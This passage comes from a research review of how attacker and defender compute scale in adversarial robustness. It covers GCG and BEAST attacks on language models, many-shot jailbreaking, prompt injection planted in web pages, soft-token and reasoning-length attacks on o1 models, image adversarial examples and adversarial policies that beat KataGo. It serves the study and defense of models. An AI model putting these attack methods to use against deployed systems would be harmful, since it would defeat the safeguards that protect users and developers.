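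Which side uses more compute depends on the level, $k$, as well as the slope. Suppose a developer uses 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs for adversarial training and an attack then takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPs per input. Even at a slope of 2, the developer would have to use 10,000 times as much training compute before a single attack took as much compute as the training. But training happens once and attackers need compute for every input, so 10,000 attacks would match the original training compute.

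Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked the same question about wars and cyberattacks. They measured the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A larger ratio means an easier attack. With the formula above, the ratio is

$$\frac{D}{A}=\frac{D^{1-s}}{k}$$

The ratio grows with $D$ when $s$ is below 1, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive scaling, and shrinks when $s$ is above 1, which they call defensive scaling.

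In their models of invasions and of attacks on software, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. When investment is high, it helps the defender, who has covered nearly everything. A wall along half of a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. A slope below 1 at today's spending could therefore rise later if adversarial training can eventually cover most of the ways to attack a model.

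### Setting up the contest

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured the slope for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, final version 2025). They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia models are weak by current standards, but they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them come mostly from size.

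Most of the tests used the models as classifiers, which answer with one of two labels. The six classification tasks were to recognize spam, tell whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two chatbot conversations (Helpful), choose the more harmless of two (Harmless), check whether two passwords matched, and tell which of two words was longer. Classification leaves no doubt about whether an attack worked, and even very small models can do most of these tasks well. The one generative task, StrongREJECT, measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests, with another language model as the judge.

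All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The simplest tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. The second, BEAST, builds a string token by token and keeps the most promising candidates, without using the target's weights. The third, GCG, is the gradient attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues also used, and it needs the weights. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, which makes it much stronger than searching for one string that works on many inputs.

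The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Without that restriction, a small model's ordinary mistakes would have looked like a lack of robustness.

Adversarial training ran in rounds:

1. The program attacked 200 training examples using the current model and added the results to a pool.
2. It put together 1,000 examples for the round. Up to 800 came from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those the model handled worst. The rest were ordinary examples, which keep the model from forgetting its original task.
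3. It trained the model on these examples and saved a copy.
4. It started again with a stronger attack. GCG took 8 steps per example at the beginning of training and 64 at the end.

The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, to keep total compute roughly similar across sizes. Howe and colleagues then tested the saved copies on 500 new examples, using up to 128 GCG steps on each.

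### Size alone is an unreliable defense

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on the Harmless task but not on spam.

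The trend was clearest on the generative task, where each larger Qwen2.5 chat model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the chat models had already received safety training. If so, size helps mainly by making safety training more effective, which is also what they found when they trained the classifiers themselves.

Other research on size is just as mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites one study in which chat-trained models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and jailbreak success within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

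Attack compute had a much more regular effect. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attack compute, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^b\kappa^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. With $a=1$, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 2 percent to 3.9 percent, or 50 percent to 67 percent. Going from 2 to 50 percent would take 49 times as much compute with $a=1$, and about 2,400 times as much with $a=0.5$.

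This formula also shows why the offense-defense slope can depend on the chosen success rate. If adversarial training lowers only $b$, the slope is the same at every success rate. If it also lowers $a$, the effort an attacker needs to reach a high success rate grows faster than the effort needed to reach a low one.

### What adversarial training bought

Five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks. More rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Adversarial training used little compute compared with pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001 percent of pretraining compute initially succeeded 50 percent of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

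Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds of adversarial training, so they needed fewer adversarial examples. They still needed more FLOPs in total, because each round takes more compute on a larger model.

Howe and colleagues measured the slope by fixing the attack's success rate at 2 percent and plotting the attack compute per input against the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples. The slope was below 1 at every model size, but they don't state its value. The value matters because a hundredfold increase in training compute would multiply the compute needed for the attack by 63 at a slope of 0.9, but only by about 4 at a slope of 0.3.

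In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an October 2024 talk about an earlier version of the results, Gleave (2024) said that doubling adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed. He was less encouraging about the absolute amounts, since the defender used orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker.

Part of that gap arises because adversarial training requires the developer to run many attacks before the attacker runs any. A round near the end of training attacks 200 examples with up to 64 steps each, so it can take as many steps as 100 of the strongest attacks in the test.

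Using a 2 percent success rate also makes attacks look as if they need little compute. An attacker who uses the plotted amount on every input succeeds about once in 50 inputs, so each success takes about 50 times that amount. A 2 percent rate is a reasonable measure for a spammer with thousands of messages to send. An attacker who must get one particular input past the classifier needs a much higher success rate, and Howe and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how fast the compute needed for that rises.

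### Attacks the training didn't include

The value of adversarial training also depends on how well it carries over to new attacks. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. This protection was still improving when training ended.

Training on a weak attack protected models much less against a strong one. Training on random strings lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and larger models benefited even less. Canale later examined all of these runs on four tasks and found that none had brought GCG's success rate down to 10 percent. The lowest rates were between 15 and 35 percent.

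Moving the adversarial text was also effective. During training, it had always come at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90 percent of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, but the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. That attack takes more compute because the attacker can't reuse calculations for an unchanged opening, but it doesn't require a new idea.

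The measured offense-defense slope of less than 1 applies when the attacker uses the attack the developer trained against, a condition that favors the defender. The slope was even lower against attacks that differed from those in training.

### Would defenders win with large enough models?

The slope was below 1 at each model size, but the curves for larger models were better for the defender. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Gleave, one of the paper's authors, had been more pessimistic in his talk. He called the balance "very offense dominated" and said it didn't seem to change much with scale, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

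Canale's reanalysis of the same data provides a quantitative check on the optimistic claim. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes, so it could not be chosen for giving the most striking result. For each of eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale calculated how much adversarial training was needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10 percent on the spam task.

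The compute needed for adversarial training grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A model 100 times as large would need about a seventh as many examples but 16 times as much compute. Pythia's pretraining compute grows faster, in proportion to $N$, so adversarial training compute fell relative to it, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

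These figures imply an offense-defense slope across model sizes. The attack always took 128 steps, and the compute for each step is proportional to $N$. Attack compute therefore grew as $N$ while the compute for adversarial training grew as $N^{0.60}$, so

$$A\propto D^{1/0.60}\approx D^{1.7}$$

The confidence interval for the exponent corresponds to a slope of about 1.3 to 2.4. By this measure, a developer who makes the model larger while training it to the same standard outpaces the attacker, as Howe and colleagues suggest.

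However, the result changes if the developer also counts the compute used to build the larger model. The table shows the case of a model 100 times as large, which therefore takes 100 times as much compute to attack.

| What counts as defense compute | Growth in defense compute | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| All training, with the same amount of pretraining text | about 100-fold | 1.0 |
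| All training, with pretraining text in proportion to model size | about 10,000-fold | 0.5 |

The last row is closest to common practice, because developers who want the most capable model for their compute increase its size and its training text together. The relevant row depends on why the developer wants a larger model. A company that would have built it anyway can count only the compute for adversarial training, but one considering a larger model purely for security should count pretraining too, and would find it a poor use of compute. A larger model also needs more compute to answer each customer's query, and this increases by about the same proportion as the compute for each step of an attack.

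The slope of 1.7 may be too high. Small models went through more rounds than large ones, with the attack getting stronger more gradually, and Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute the small models needed. The compute needed would then appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but they cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle the matter. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from -0.37 to 0.87. The exponent may also rise with size, although the evidence for this wasn't statistically significant. If it does, extending the trend from small models to large ones would overstate the defender's advantage.

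On three other tasks, the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, which would favor the defender even more. Canale concluded that scaling helps on two of them but considered the evidence too weak on the third, the word-length task. These results all come from Howe and colleagues' original training runs, so they are a check on that team's analysis, not an independent replication. Canale found no other paper that directly measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

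### Does the attacker have to pay for the larger model?

The calculation above also assumes that the attacker runs the search on the target model. The attacker needs 128 steps against every model, so attacking a larger model requires more compute only because each step does. An attacker who can search on a small model and use the result against a large one avoids most of that increase.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by running GCG on a Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters and using the resulting text on Qwen3 8B, a model 16 times as large. The text worked on 15 percent of requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then leveled off, after which more compute on the small model didn't help. An attacker can therefore use transfer to get some successes with little compute, but can't rely on it for a particular request. A 15 percent success rate is more than enough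 for an attacker who needs only 2 percent, as in the slope measurement. But Qwen3 8B had not gone through Howe and colleagues' adversarial training, which might have blocked more of the transferred attacks.

The long-run claim also rests on narrow experiments, which used one kind of adversarial training on classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. The results apply fairly directly to the classifiers that companies use to screen requests and replies. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which attackers can fool in many more ways than by adding a short string to the prompt. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that methods that search the model's internal representations could change the slope in the defender's favor.

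A better defense can also raise robustness without any change in scale, as Anthropic's redesigned classifiers appear to have done. A slope measured with a single method cannot predict such improvements in defenses or attacks. Howe and colleagues point out that larger models and more data have made image classifiers more robust without fully solving the problem, and that longer reasoning may be another way to use compute to make language models more robust.

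### Does training hold up against longer attacks?

Attackers can also increase their effort by making each attack longer. Two studies tested whether training on short attacks protects a model against long ones and reached quite different conclusions.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attacker's effort is the number of example dialogues, or shots. Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five shots on their set of malicious requests, but worked consistently with 256. They fitted the results with

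$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

where $P$ is the probability of a particular harmful reply after $n$ shots. The constant $C$ sets the level of resistance, $\alpha$ is how quickly more shots wear it down, and $K$ is a floor that more shots can't remove.

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ unchanged. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten shots. This also raised only $C$, whether they used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The trained models were safer against short attacks, but additional shots weakened their resistance at the same rate as before.

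Raising the level $C$ can still greatly increase the number of shots an attacker needs. If $K$ is zero, the number needed to reach a given probability is proportional to $C^{1/\alpha}$, so doubling $C$ multiplies it by 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by 16 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. This might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But maximum prompt lengths grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, and Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of shots needed.

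The problem was worse for larger models. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they had a higher $\alpha$, and the attack needed fewer shots against them, because they are better at learning from examples in the prompt. By the same formula, a higher $\alpha$ also means that a given increase in $C$ gives less protection. Howe and colleagues found the opposite for short adversarial strings, where larger models benefited more from training. Scale seems to make models more robust to attacks that exploit their mistakes but less robust to attacks that exploit their abilities.

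Later work suggests that training can change the exponent, which describes how fast an attack improves with effort, at least in some models, although Anil and colleagues' methods didn't. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples of the attack paired with refusals made success rise much more slowly with the number of shots. A comment in an online discussion of Hughes and colleagues' repeated-attempts attack pointed to a similar but smaller effect from circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the internal patterns behind harmful replies.

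Other defenses may also take much less compute than training. Anil and colleagues put warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt, which cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61 to 2 percent on one category of requests. This adds only a little text to each query, but the team hadn't yet tested how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate use.

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result for the kind of adversarial string that Howe and colleagues used. They argue that a developer can protect a model against strings of length $M$ by training only on strings of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. If they are right, doubling the length of the training strings quadruples the length of the attack strings that the model can withstand.

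The theoretical argument concerns a very simple model, a single-layer network without the nonlinear steps of a real language model, which predicts numbers from examples in its input. The attacker adds $M_{\text{test}}$ corrupted examples, and the developer has trained the model on inputs with $M_{\text{train}}$ of them. Fu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the model's error in which the part that depends on these lengths is proportional to

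$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

The limit stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ doubles while $M_{\text{test}}$ quadruples.

They then trained five real models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, its success rate was strongly correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models. Training on 20-token strings reduced success by at least 30 percent even for the longest attacks. The correlation supports the idea that training on short strings helps against longer ones. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because success would also rise with $M_{\text{test}}$ and fall with $M_{\text{train}}$ under many other formulas.

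The savings in training time were moderate. Training Vicuna 7B, one of the five models, took 10.2 hours with 5-token strings, 13.8 hours with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token strings. Under the square-root rule, training on 50-token strings instead of 20-token ones would protect against attack strings about six times as long and take roughly 50 percent longer. But length is only one part of an attacker's effort, and Fu and colleagues didn't measure how much more compute the longer attacks required.

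Protection against other kinds of attack was uneven. An attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction had succeeded 76 percent of the time on Vicuna, and training on 20-token strings stopped it completely. Training on 5-token strings cut the success rate of PAIR, a rewriting attack, from 84 to 53 percent. Training on 50-token strings took twice as long but gave no further protection, with a success rate of 55 percent.

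## Did more training compute make image classifiers and Go programs hard to attack?

Image classifiers became harder to fool as developers used more training compute, but each gain took far more compute than the last. Go programs that play much better than any person still lose to attackers trained with about a tenth of the compute. Researchers have studied both for longer than they have studied chatbots, and in both it is much easier to state exactly what an attacker may do.

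### A limit on the change to the picture

Most of the image research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker has the classifier's weights and may change every color value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. If $\delta$ is the change, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}$$

where the left side is the largest change to any single value. The usual attack takes many small steps. Each step moves every value in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, then trims any change that exceeds the limit.

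Researchers score image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. They usually measure it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by the result.

Robust accuracy is a success rate at one fixed budget. The budget limits how much an attack can change the image, and AutoAttack searches about equally hard against any defense, so the score doesn't show what a longer search would achieve. It can show how much a defender gains by using more compute, but not an offense-defense slope like the one Howe and colleagues measured.

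### Diminishing returns on CIFAR-10

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 percent in 2018 to 71 percent in 2023, often through very large models from industrial labs. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how long this could continue. They trained 320 classifiers, varying the model's size, the length of training, the number of attack steps in training and the use of a million computer-generated images. They then took the best classifier at each level of compute and fitted

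$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha=0.01$. At that exponent, ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy from 60 percent to only 61.4 percent, and reaching 66 percent takes about 14,000 times as much. The second figure is very rough. An exponent that rounds to 0.01 could put it anywhere from about 600 to nearly 200 million.

The curve is also based on one team's training runs, which fell short of the best results at the time. Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe that had reportedly reached 63.58 percent, but they got 59.92 percent and couldn't find out why.

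Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a more detailed law. They trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and repeated this with image generators of different quality. With $N$ parameters and $D$ images, the loss under attack followed

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

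The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. More realistic training images lower $E$ and change $B$.

According to the law, the previous record holder was too large and had trained on too few images. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, scored about one percentage point higher. The team's largest run used more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs and set a new record of 73.71 percent.

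But the law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs. That is close to a billion times the compute of their record run, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates so far that it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but even a million times the compute of the record run would be impractical.

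### When people fail too

To find out why the curve levels off below 100 percent, the team looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled their best classifier. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the classifier.

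Removing those 727 images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. Part of its shortfall from 100 percent on the original test therefore comes from a flaw in the threat model, which assumes that a change of 8 steps never alters the right answer.

The estimate of 90 percent for people is less reliable. It assumes people would have correctly labeled all the images the classifier got right. The same three people also mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so some of their errors came from the tiny, blurry pictures rather than the attack. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

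### The best image classifiers now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28 percent for CIFAR-10 and 62.12 percent for ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel value by only 4 steps. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unsubmitted models may have done better.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set both records by modifying classifiers that other teams had already trained. The method suppresses small variations in a network's internal values around their averages, which removes much of an attack's effect but little of what the network needs to recognize the object. It raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71 percent without another large training run. Under Debenedetti and colleagues' law, the same gain would have taken about eight times as much training compute.

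At 75 percent robust accuracy, an attacker who can choose the photograph needs to try only about four on average to find one that fools the classifier. The defender also gives up accuracy on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 record holder gets 93.6 percent of unattacked images right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8 and 91.0 percent.

Robustness on other kinds of image tests also improves slowly with model size. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that making models ten times as large reduced attack success by about 13.4 percent on average, while using ten times as much data reduced it by about 3.2 percent. Those tests used random changes, masks and shifts of style, which are easier to withstand than an attack optimized against the model's weights.

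### Training a program to beat KataGo

In the board game Go, an attacker can be a program trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The attacker's effort is the compute used to train it, which researchers can express as a fraction of the victim's training compute. The victim in most of this research is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much KataGo searches.

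In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training (days on one Nvidia V100 processor), or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

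A new attacker trained against the repaired KataGo took 164 GPU-days to start beating it when it played without search, about eight times as long as before. After 2,223 GPU-days, the attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99 percent until just before the capture.

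The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games when using 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. Later work, using a higher estimate of KataGo's compute, puts it at 10 percent. Both figures are only upper limits on the effort required, because an untried method might need less. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines "training-compute robustness" as the least compute that any training method needs to produce an attacker that reaches a given win rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. For a win rate of 50 percent, this can't exceed the victim's own training compute, because training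 a copy of the victim would be enough.

### Three defenses and the attackers that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and did this for nine rounds.
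- **A different network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, in case the local view was causing the blunder.

All three failed against newly trained attackers. The table shows each attacker's total training compute, including the compute used to train any earlier attacker it was built from.

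| Defense | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
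| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

The 467 percent figure is misleading because the transformer program was trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original attacker to it took about another 409 GPU-days, which is less than it took to train the program.

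Practice positions stopped the original attacker, but attackers succeeded again with small variations of the ring. Adapting a May 2023 attacker to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of KataGo's total compute. But nearly all of that total went into playing well. Only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games used the practice positions, so defense probably took less than 100 GPU-days over those 17 months. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack takes little compute. But protection against one ring doesn't carry over to a slightly different one, although a human beginner can easily learn to handle them all.

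The nine rounds of training gave KataGo real protection when it also searched deeply. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Even the ninth-round attacker won only 59 percent at 4,096 visits, with more than three times the compute that the original attacker had used to reach 97 percent. The defense helped little when KataGo searched less. At 256 visits, the separately trained attacker was winning more than 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.

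The defense also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the version from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66 percent of games. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks would allow many more rounds and perhaps produce a fully robust program.

Tseng and colleagues built a program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), they describe it as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

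### How far the comparison with language models goes

Failure is easiest to identify in Go, where the final score shows who won. In image tests, each picture has a right answer, although the invalid images show that an attack can change the right answer. Tests of language models depend much more on a judge to decide whether the model failed.

Developers also know the allowed attacks in advance, because the rules are fixed. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, and an image attacker can't change any color value by more than a set limit. Adversarial training still left large gaps in both cases, so the endless variety of language can't be the only reason that language models are hard to protect.

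Attackers trained against one victim often do badly against another. The original ring attacker won only 2.5 percent of games against the transformer program before researchers adapted the attacker, and 6.1 percent against Leela Zero, another strong program. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a similar pattern with other trained agents. It tested 432 versions of an attack against each of six defenses, and the strongest 5 percent differed greatly between defenses. Here too, tests of a new defense therefore need attacks adapted to it.

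KataGo's attackers could practice against a frozen copy for as long as they liked. A company that hosts its own language model can make such practice difficult. But a successful strategy can spread without any further training. A member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

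## Does longer reasoning by the defending model raise the attacker's cost?

Longer reasoning made OpenAI's first reasoning models much harder to attack on tasks with clear rules. Tests on 2026 models show smaller and less consistent gains, and the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every query. As with KataGo's search, a developer can increase reasoning after training without knowing which attacks to expect.

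### Reasoning on one axis, attack on the other

Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarially training them for the tasks. They only had the models reason for longer, as a customer might to get a better answer.

They present most results as grids. Reasoning increases from left to right, and the attacker's resources increase from bottom to top. Depending on the attack, those resources are the length of the prompt, the number of queries, the number of optimization steps or the number of malicious instructions on a web page. The color of each cell gives the attack's success rate. An invented grid for the many-shot attack might look like this:

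| Example dialogues in the prompt | 1 unit of reasoning | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 16 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Each row shows the same attack against increasing amounts of reasoning. Comparing cells with equal success rates shows how fast the attacker's effort has to grow. Here the attacker needs 16 examples to succeed half the time against one unit of reasoning, and 64 examples against four units. Effort rises in proportion to reasoning, so the offense-defense slope is 1.

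Zaremba and colleagues mainly find that, on many tasks, the success rate of an attack of fixed strength tends toward zero as the defending model reasons longer. That is encouraging, but an attacker can also add resources, and they don't report slopes for their real grids.

### Sums, web pages and rules

In the simplest tests, the models had to add or multiply two numbers, or solve harder problems from a standard mathematics collection. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any text between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

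With enough reasoning, the many-shot attack's success rate approached zero for every task and goal. In some cases the rate rose before it fell, because a model with very little reasoning couldn't multiply the right answer by seven, as the attacker's pattern required.

More reasoning also helped the model resist an automated attacker that learned from each failure and had up to 25 tries, both in arithmetic and in an internal test of whether the model followed an unambiguous rule. It reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings. In a longer browsing task, a single planted instruction worked less than 20 percent of the time even with little reasoning, and almost never with more. Planting up to 256 instructions didn't help the attacker much.

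The strongest attack used the model's weights to calculate "soft tokens", strings of numbers that replace words but don't match any real word. Customers of a hosted model can't enter these. Longer reasoning helped on nearly every task, but an attacker with enough soft tokens still often succeeded. In one case the model correctly worked out the answer, 259, and noted that it should ignore the tagged text, but then answered 42, so an attack can change the answer even when the reasoning is correct.

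Zaremba and colleagues measured effort directly by having 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five reasoning settings. The red-teamers didn't know which setting they were attacking, and they continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each. A success took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest setting, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. With only 20 successes per setting, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase from lowest to highest runs from about 1.1-fold to 3.9-fold. Zaremba and colleagues also don't say how much more compute the highest setting used, so the result doesn't show whether the attacker's effort grew as fast as the defender's compute.

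### When the rules leave room

Longer reasoning made little difference on requests for help with real misuse, such as phishing. The automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information, which the model's rules allowed. The grader still counted this as a success because the answer was relevant to the original request.

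Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the grader and the rules, not to a failure of robustness. That fairly describes the model's behavior, but the information is just as useful to an attacker whether or not the rules allowed it.

Results were better against 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers applied to 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned longer, even though the score counted only the worst tenth of the replies to each request.

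Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell instructions from data.
2. A specification says what the model may do and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification.
4. The model can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike any in its training.

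Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the fourth. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law more reliably with more time to think but can't close its loopholes.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can also try to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues' "think less" attack adds text that leads the model to cut its reasoning short. It was effective against o1-mini but much less so against o1-preview. Developers can easily detect unusually short reasoning.

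Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops, and suggest that attackers could cause such loops deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping". But difficult cases might produce both longer reasoning and more failures. Zaremba and colleagues hadn't trained the models to use the extra reasoning well, and they consider such training a promising way to improve robustness.

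A later attack did exploit long reasoning by flooding it with harmless content. Fortune (2025) reports that the attack succeeded 27 percent of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80 percent of the time with extended reasoning.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In its tests, OpenAI judged only the final answer, and it hides its models' reasoning from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an attacker can see the reasoning. They tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

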